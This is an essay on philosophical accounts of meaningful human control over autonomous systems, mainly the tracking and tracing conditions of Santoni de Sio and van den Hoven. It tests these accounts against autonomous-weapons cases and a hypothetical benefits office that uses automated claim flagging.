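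In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that a robot choosing its own targets without supervision on a modern battlefield would fail the tracking condition. It would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and also civilians who had apparently joined an armed resistance from those who had not. Their judgement concerned the technology of the time, and they left open the possibility that later weapons could pass.

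The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons a system should track. They must be human reasons, but they could belong to designers, programmers or legislators. A weapon that did not fire on a hospital when its operator ordered it to could therefore meet the condition by responding to the reasons behind the law. Anyone applying the condition first has to decide which people and moral norms are relevant, and people who accept the definition may still disagree about that.

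### Tracing

The tracing condition develops Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. It starts from the case of a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. The driver was too drunk to control the car properly when it crashed, but we still hold them responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. Philosophers say that the driver's responsibility *traces back* to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

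The drunk driver's case involves one person's earlier and later actions, whereas an autonomous weapon involves many people, and some of the steps between their choices and the harm happen inside a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use aviation to show how tracing can work in such a case. Airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft. Pilots normally defer to these systems in an emergency, although they can override them. A pilot should check before taking off whether the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. If they fail to check and later cannot avoid a collision, they may be responsible for it because of that earlier failure.

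But pilots can't check everything themselves. They rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of these people fails to do their job, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check what a system will do.

For a system to pass the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it must meet both of these requirements:

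- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

To satisfy the tracing condition, the same person must understand the weapon and expect to take the blame for what it does. If these are split between two people, neither satisfies it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think tracing should help prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame afterwards. Someone who knows what a weapon cannot do and expects to answer for the result has both the knowledge and the motive to stop others from misusing it.

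Modern weapons may make this kind of understanding difficult. EJIL: Talk! points out that the UN experts' wording could cover loose networks in which a sensor finds a target, a separate program analyses the data and a separate weapon fires. The components may change from one attack to the next. A person who has to understand the system's capabilities may then struggle to say even what the system consists of.

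### Two commanders

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test their account on two difficult cases. In the first, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage.

They conclude that this attack meets both conditions. Tracing is straightforward, because the commander understands the weapon and is plainly culpable. Tracking is more surprising, since the weapon ignores important moral reasons, such as the presence of civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that it responds to the reasons of the commander who deployed it, wrong though these are, and to the features of the battlefield that the commander wants it to respond to. (This takes "reasons" to mean the considerations that move the commander. If it meant considerations that really justify an attack, as Veluwenkamp (2022) argues it should,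 the weapon would fail the tracking condition.)

On this reading, a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be used to commit a war crime, just as a murderer can have full control of a rifle. That control is one reason we blame the murderer, so there is no responsibility gap in such cases. But meaningful human control is an incomplete answer to the objection about unlawful harm, because it helps prevent such harm only if the people in control want to prevent it.

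In the second case, nobody intends to do wrong. The programmers know exactly what the weapon cannot do, but do not feel responsible for its use because they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but overrate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Suppose it then kills civilians in conditions that the programmers knew it could not handle.

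Tracing fails because no one person meets both requirements. The programmers understand the weapon, and the commanders understand that they may have to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

This verdict is stricter than the definition. The programmers could surely have realised that others might blame them, if they had thought about it. If that were enough, they would satisfy both requirements and tracing would succeed. The verdict makes sense only if the person must actually be aware of their own responsibility. That reading fits better with the aim of prevention, since people who could have felt responsible but didn't lacked that motive to warn anybody.

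Training the commanders properly would close the gap. So would making a programmer who knows the weapon's limits aware of their own share of responsibility, because tracing needs only one person who meets both requirements. Merely declaring the commanders liable would not close it. The victims' families would have someone to sue, but the commanders would know no more about the weapon, and they might become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the programmers' silence.

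### Control without reviewing each decision

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether a person must decide on every attack. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human operator must always make a "near-time decision" to start an attack. Mark Roorda argues that NATO's procedures for choosing targets can provide enough control even if nobody takes part at the moment of attack. If commanders follow the procedures, they will use a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, responsibility traces back to their decision to do so.

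Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the principle that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in time or space. Neither tracking nor tracing therefore requires anyone to review each decision. The people in control need not be gates, as Article 36 demanded, or even switches, provided that the weapon responds to the right reasons and a suitable person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

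They doubt, however, that existing procedures are enough. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon: whether it can comply with the law in the particular place where it would be used, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over. A general ordered to assess all this may still be unable to. Commanders who rely heavily on computers may also feel less responsible for the results, whatever the rules say.

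Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as *necessary* conditions for meaningful human control. A system that fails either one is not under such control, but meeting both does not prove that it is, since there may be other conditions they have not identified. They go slightly further in their verdict on the commander who knowingly breaks the law, where they treat the two conditions as sufficient.

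The two conditions largely fail to answer people who object to machine killing because they believe a person must make each decision to kill. Suppose a weapon reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and a well-trained commander understands its limits and accepts responsibility for everything it does. The weapon could meet both conditions while selecting and killing people whom no human had considered individually.

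## Can tracking and tracing serve as a general template?

The definitions of tracking and tracing are not limited to weapons. Researchers have applied them to cars, surgical robots and recruitment, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts them to scientific research. If they also suited benefit decisions, an office could use one standard instead of separate tests for catching errors, accountability and dignity.

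The best argument for this is that the two conditions apply to a whole organisation. Suppose again that an update makes the benefits system misread an employer's wage records, and the manager delays the repair. A test of the caseworker may find nothing wrong, but the system no longer tracks the relevant facts, because it flags people who never earned the wages in their files. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing emergencies, treats meaningful human control as a property of people, institutions and machines together, from design to review.

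A token human presence also doesn't help meet either condition. A clerk who approves every flag without reading it doesn't make the stops any more responsive to reasons, and doesn't have to understand the system. An office that employs such a clerk could still meet both conditions, but only through what other people and the software do.

The conditions also leave open whose reasons a system should track. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the substance of meaningful control depends on the answer. A supporter of the template can treat this gap as an advantage, because each purpose of oversight could supply its own reasons. The office would specify the claimant's entitlement to the money as the reason to track when the purpose is catching errors, and the claimant's interest in being heard when it is protecting dignity.

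Finally, the template suits work that nobody could review case by case. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose AI agent answers, schedules and declines dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the agent's purpose, but checking only overall patterns would not be detailed enough to protect what she cares about. They suggest that she set rules, values and conditions under which the agent refers messages back to her, then inspect the logs and revise her instructions. The agent should track her *distal* reasons, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, as well as *proximal* ones, such as her intention to send a particular draft.

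### Making the conditions usable

An engineer can't tell from the definitions what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes four properties that are more practical, and illustrates them with an imagined hiring system. Candidates record answers to set questions. Software trained on interviews with current employees and their annual appraisals scores the candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Everyone who scores above a threshold automatically advances to the next round, and neither the candidates nor the employer gets an explanation of the scores.

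- **A moral operating domain.** The organisation defines where the system should operate and which moral reasons apply there, and the software stays within those limits. An employer may want less discrimination, while candidates may want control over how they present themselves.
- **Compatible representations.** People and software work from compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. For example, the employer, the candidates and the software should agree on what counts as "teamwork".
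- **Ability and authority.** Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations may lack the ability to control it.
- **Links to responsible people.** People who make morally significant decisions about the system know that they are responsible for them. For any outcome, an investigator can readily identify the human decisions that led to it.

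The last property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. Tracing needs only one suitable person, but this property applies to everyone who makes such decisions and requires records of what they decided. The benefits office would have to log who set the score at which the system flags a claim, and who accepted the faulty update.

In their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee it. Each property is a matter of degree. How much of each is enough depends on the setting, and they do not specify an amount.

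*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) maps everyone who can influence a system by their distance from the technology. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, designers and trainers are further away, and regulators, government and society are furthest. To map a particular system, an organisation identifies the system's parts, then the people close to its operation, then the more distant ones. The organisation also works out how each of them exerts control and whether the technology responds to their reasons.

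The map also shows how control can improve as users learn from experience and as designers or regulators change the system. For instance, if an appeal reveals that the benefits system misread someone's wages, the supplier should hear about it and fix the software. Otherwise the tribunal will correct one claim while the same fault affects others.

Calvert admits that the framework captures tracking less well than tracing, because somebody has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. For example, Calvert suggests that doctors might have to review and approve an AI system's diagnoses before treatment begins. That may be wise, but neither tracking nor tracing requires it, so whoever applies the framework to medicine has to take the requirement from medical ethics or law.

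Researchers are also trying to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measures of behaviour for drivers who share control with an automated car or take turns with it. Using both is sensible because the drone experiment suggested that people can feel responsible for a crash they could not have prevented.

### Responsive, but no more accurate

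*Crisis Governance at the Joints* states that, to meet the tracking condition, a system must represent the facts accurately enough for its task, which implies a minimum standard. A reviewer who is there to catch errors has to reduce them, and meeting that standard doesn't show whether the reviewer does.

Suppose the benefits office requires at least 85 percent of its decisions on flagged claims to be right. The system gets 90 percent right alone, 92 percent with the first caseworker, and 85 percent with the careful but less accurate caseworker. All three meet the standard, although the careful caseworker adds 50 errors a month compared with the system alone.

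A standard of 91 percent would give the right result for all three, but only by luck. Once a new version of the system gets 99 percent of its flags right, the first caseworker's overrides lower the office's accuracy to about 97 percent. The office still passes, even though review has nearly tripled its errors.

A supporter could reply that tracking is also a matter of degree, so the office should compare how well it tracks the relevant reasons with and without the caseworker. That would work, but the office would need the correction rate, the false override rate and a view of how much worse a wrongful stop is than a wrongful payment. These all come from the test for catching errors.

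Tracking does help find faults that have not yet caused many errors. The office could run a set of old claims through the software twice, changing only the employer's name the second time. If the name alone changes a result, the software is responding to something irrelevant, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. The office could then change a fact that should matter, such as the date a job ended, and check that the result changes. These tests take none of the caseworker's time.

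Systems can also track bad reasons. Suppose the manager falls behind on a savings target and lowers the score at which the system flags a claim. The system then stops more payments, as the manager intended. If the relevant reasons are the manager's, the system tracks them well, as the weapon in an unlawful attack tracked its commander's. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still produce results that society finds morally unacceptable.

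### An informed person, but no forum

Tracing fits accountability more closely, but it covers only two of the five conditions a caseworker must meet to answer to claimants for stopped payments.

| Condition for accountability | Tracing | The four properties |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what the system can and cannot do | Required | Required |
| Knows the grounds for this particular decision | Not required | Partly: records link the outcome to earlier human decisions |
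| Knows in advance that they may have to answer | Required, on the stricter reading | Required |
| Can decide against the system without penalty | Not required | Partly: ability and authority, but no protection from penalties |
| Faces a forum that can question them and bring about consequences | Not required | Not required |

The person who satisfies tracing may also have nothing to do with individual cases. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* points out that the two conditions need to hold for only some of the people involved. An engineer at the supplier who understood the software and accepted responsibility for its effects could therefore satisfy tracing for the whole benefits office. But the engineer has never seen the claimant's file, so they could tell a tribunal little about why this payment stopped, and they have no power to restart it.

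Other researchers have tried to supply what is missing. Verdiesen and colleagues, whose work Calvert reviews, designed a framework to close accountability gaps in the use of autonomous weapons. It covers the technology, the people who work with it and the institutions that govern it, each before, during and after deployment. Calvert thinks later work on meaningful human control has filled at least some of the gaps they saw. Calvert also draws on research into "contestable AI", which recommends human review on request and tools that let affected people scrutinise decisions.

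Such measures could give claimants something close to a forum. They are compatible with the tracking and tracing conditions, but neither condition requires them.

Baum and colleagues propose that people who set an AI agent's rules should have to answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. This would fit the head of the benefits office, who may never see an individual claim. It is closer to accountability than tracing is, but claimants would still need somebody with the power to demand an answer from the head.

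### The office without a caseworker

Now suppose the benefits office has no caseworker. The software reads each claimant's records and statement, applies every exemption correctly, and stops a payment only when the rules and the facts support it. A well-trained manager understands the software's limits, monitors its results and accepts responsibility for them. The office could meet both conditions, yet no human would consider any of the 1,000 claimants whose payments are at stake each month.

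The arrangement fails both forms of the dignity test, because no person makes the final decision or reads what a claimant has said. If a claimant explained that they were caring for their father, they might receive the right decision and a suitable reply, but both would come from software.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, designing a tool does not count as involvement in the decisions it makes, so all 1,000 decisions would be solely automated, however conscientious the designers were. This result differs from the template's, but the two positions are compatible, because a designer can have a great deal of control over how a system treats claimants in general without taking part in the decision about any one of them.

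Supporters of the template might answer that it can include the claimant's point of view. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list candidates' control over how they present themselves among the moral reasons a hiring system might have to respect. They also say that candidates' ability to represent themselves would be badly impaired if they had no way to give feedback. A benefits office could likewise include a claimant's interest in being heard among the reasons its system has to respect.

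But software that reads statements and changes its decisions accordingly would seem to respond to that interest. To rule out such software, the office would have to require a *person* to consider each statement, which would add the test for individual attention to the template.

### Reasons that count and reasons that move people

Veluwenkamp, who also co-authored the four properties, thinks that the usual account of tracking confuses *motivating* reasons, which are the reasons for which people act, with *normative* reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason to take it, but no normative one.

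Several researchers have described tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this conflicts with the theory of responsibility behind the tracking condition. On that theory, an addict has a motivating reason to take a drug but lacks control, because they cannot act on the good, or normative, reasons to stop. Control must therefore mean responding to normative reasons.

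On this reading, the manager's savings target explains why the manager wants more payments to stop, but it is not a reason to stop paying someone who is entitled to the money. A system that served the target at the claimants' expense would fail the tracking condition.

But the normative reading creates a problem for supporters of tracking who also use it to identify who is responsible. They hold that the people whose reasons a system tracks are in control of it, which works only if reasons belong to particular people. According to many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else. If the harm of a wrongful stop gives the caseworker, the manager and the supplier the same reason to prevent it, we cannot tell which of them is responsible from the fact that the system responds to that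 reason.

Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject some widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but the theory of responsibility they started from would no longer support their view. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing for that instead.

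I think the last option is right, and it weakens the template only slightly. We would use tracking to assess how the system behaves and tracing to find someone responsible for it. This also makes it clearer that the conditions serve different purposes, so passing one gives an office no reason to expect to pass the other. But somebody still has to determine what the normative reasons are. People who disagree about whether a late form justifies stopping a payment will also disagree about whether the system tracks the right reasons, and neither condition can resolve that disagreement.

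### Whose control, and over what?

The phrase "meaningful human control" is also ambiguous. "Meaningful" may mean that the control must be more than a formality, or that the human must be suitably qualified. Some people use the phrase to express a different worry, that machines should not decide what is valuable in life. "Control" may mean control over a system's training data, its inputs, its outputs, or whether it is used at all. In the benefits office, the caseworker has some control over the system's outputs but none over what employers report.

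The human whose control is being assessed may be a designer, an operator, a government or the person the decision affects. Claimants have more control over their situation if they know that the system relies on employers' reports, because they can check their payslips and correct mistakes early. They may have very little control even when the office's managers have a lot.

"Human control" could even mean human-like control. If a machine responded to moral reasons as a good official would, it might satisfy tracking without anyone taking part in its decisions. Tracing does require a person, but that person may have finished their work before the system received its first claim.

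This ambiguity doesn't refute tracking and tracing, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control", and a definition can leave out some of a phrase's ordinary meanings. Calvert's map also covers many of the people and decisions that a narrow focus on the operator would miss. But if an office announces that its system is "under meaningful human control", claimants may expect a qualified person to check their case, when the office means only that the software responds to suitable reasons and that somebody understands it.

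### What control can achieve

Linda Eggert (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, doubts that human control would solve the problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility that people expect it to solve. She uses "human control" to mean a person's direct, real-time control over life-and-death decisions once a weapon is active, so her objections apply only partly to tracking and tracing.

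On compliance, Eggert points out that the law of war permits some killing that is morally wrong, such as killing civilians as a side effect of an attack in an unjust war. A person who keeps a weapon within the law may still let it kill wrongly, so we first need to know which principles the weapon should comply with.

Likewise, in the Michigan benefits case, a system that responded perfectly to the agency's method of averaging wages would have reproduced the agency's mistake. Veluwenkamp could reply that such a system would not track the reasons that matter. That is a good answer, but it again depends on someone having identified the right reasons by other means.

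Eggert's main point about dignity is that humans are capable of extreme cruelty, so putting one in control does not guarantee respect. She suggests that people may value our capacity to understand how grave it is to take a life, and to feel guilt or regret afterwards. Such regret might make sense only for someone with a suitable causal connection to the death. Even then, we would have to weigh its value against any lives that a more precise machine would save.

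Tracing would preserve such a connection, but it could be a very distant one. A manager who chose the benefits software may sincerely regret that it sometimes wrongly stops payments, yet never learn the name of anyone it harmed. For someone who wants individual attention, regret about a policy comes too late and is too general.

Eggert distinguishes punishment, which is fair only if the person was morally responsible, from compensation, which doesn't require moral responsibility. For example, states can owe reparations for unjust wars after the people who started them have died. A failure of tracing is therefore a more serious problem for blaming someone than for compensating a claimant.

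Eggert does think control can help establish responsibility. If a person could and should have stepped in to prevent a harm, failing to do so is a wrongful omission. Tracing extends this idea to earlier omissions, such as the manager's delay in repairing the fault. This is an advantage over tests that cover only the caseworker.

Eggert's last objection is that control and autonomy conflict. Autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they act faster than people can. If a person must always be able to intervene in time, much of that advantage disappears, so demanding meaningful human control may amount to demanding a ban. She also warns against avoiding the problem by defining autonomy as compatible with human control.

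Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support their definition with a general theory that control does not depend on being able to intervene. If that theory is right, the conflict largely disappears, but only because the theory accepts a kind of control in which claimants get no individual attention.

### Filling in the blanks

A supporter could accept these limits and still defend the template by arguing that tracking and tracing were always meant to leave some terms open, to be defined by the purpose of the oversight. For catching errors, a system would be reliable enough only if review reduced the total harm from mistakes. For dignity, the reasons the office must respond to would include whether a person has considered the claimant's statement before the payment stops. The office could add a right of appeal to a tribunal in the same way.

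Filled in this way, the template leads to the same verdicts as the separate tests, but only because it now contains them. Someone who knew only the definitions of tracking and tracing could not work out that review should be compared with automatic stops, or that a claimant should get a reply. Because the template can include any requirement, it does not help in choosing between them.

The template also hides conflicts between purposes, such as the conflict between accuracy and attention when the caseworker reviews only the 300 uncertain flags. It could list both among the relevant reasons, but it would not specify how much accuracy to give up for attention. An office that reported only whether it had met the combined standard would conceal how it had balanced the two.

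The tracking and tracing conditions can still expose faults that past results may not reveal, and they apply to designers, suppliers and managers, whom a test of the caseworker would not cover.

Tracking and tracing are much less useful for judging the caseworker. Suppose the benefits office replaces its first caseworker with the one who overturns 60 flags at random. The manager understands the system as well as before, so tracing is unaffected. About 85 percent of decisions are still right, so the office may also meet whatever minimum it has set for tracking, even though the new caseworker's overrides are worthless.

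The template therefore works better as a check on the organisation than on the reviewer. The office could run this check before first using the system and after every major update. It would test the software with pairs of claims that differ in one fact and ask the supplier, the manager and the caseworker what the system cannot do and who would answer for the consequences.

Suppose the supplier's engineers know the system cannot detect when an employer has reported wages under the wrong name, but assume the office checks for this. The manager accepts responsibility for the system but believes the software catches such mistakes. The caseworker has never heard of the problem. Tracing fails, as it did for the programmers and commanders. Measuring the caseworker's correction rate might show that wrong flags were getting through, but not that the engineers already knew why. Once the engineers tell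 the manager, the manager can have someone confirm the name with the employer before the system flags a claim.
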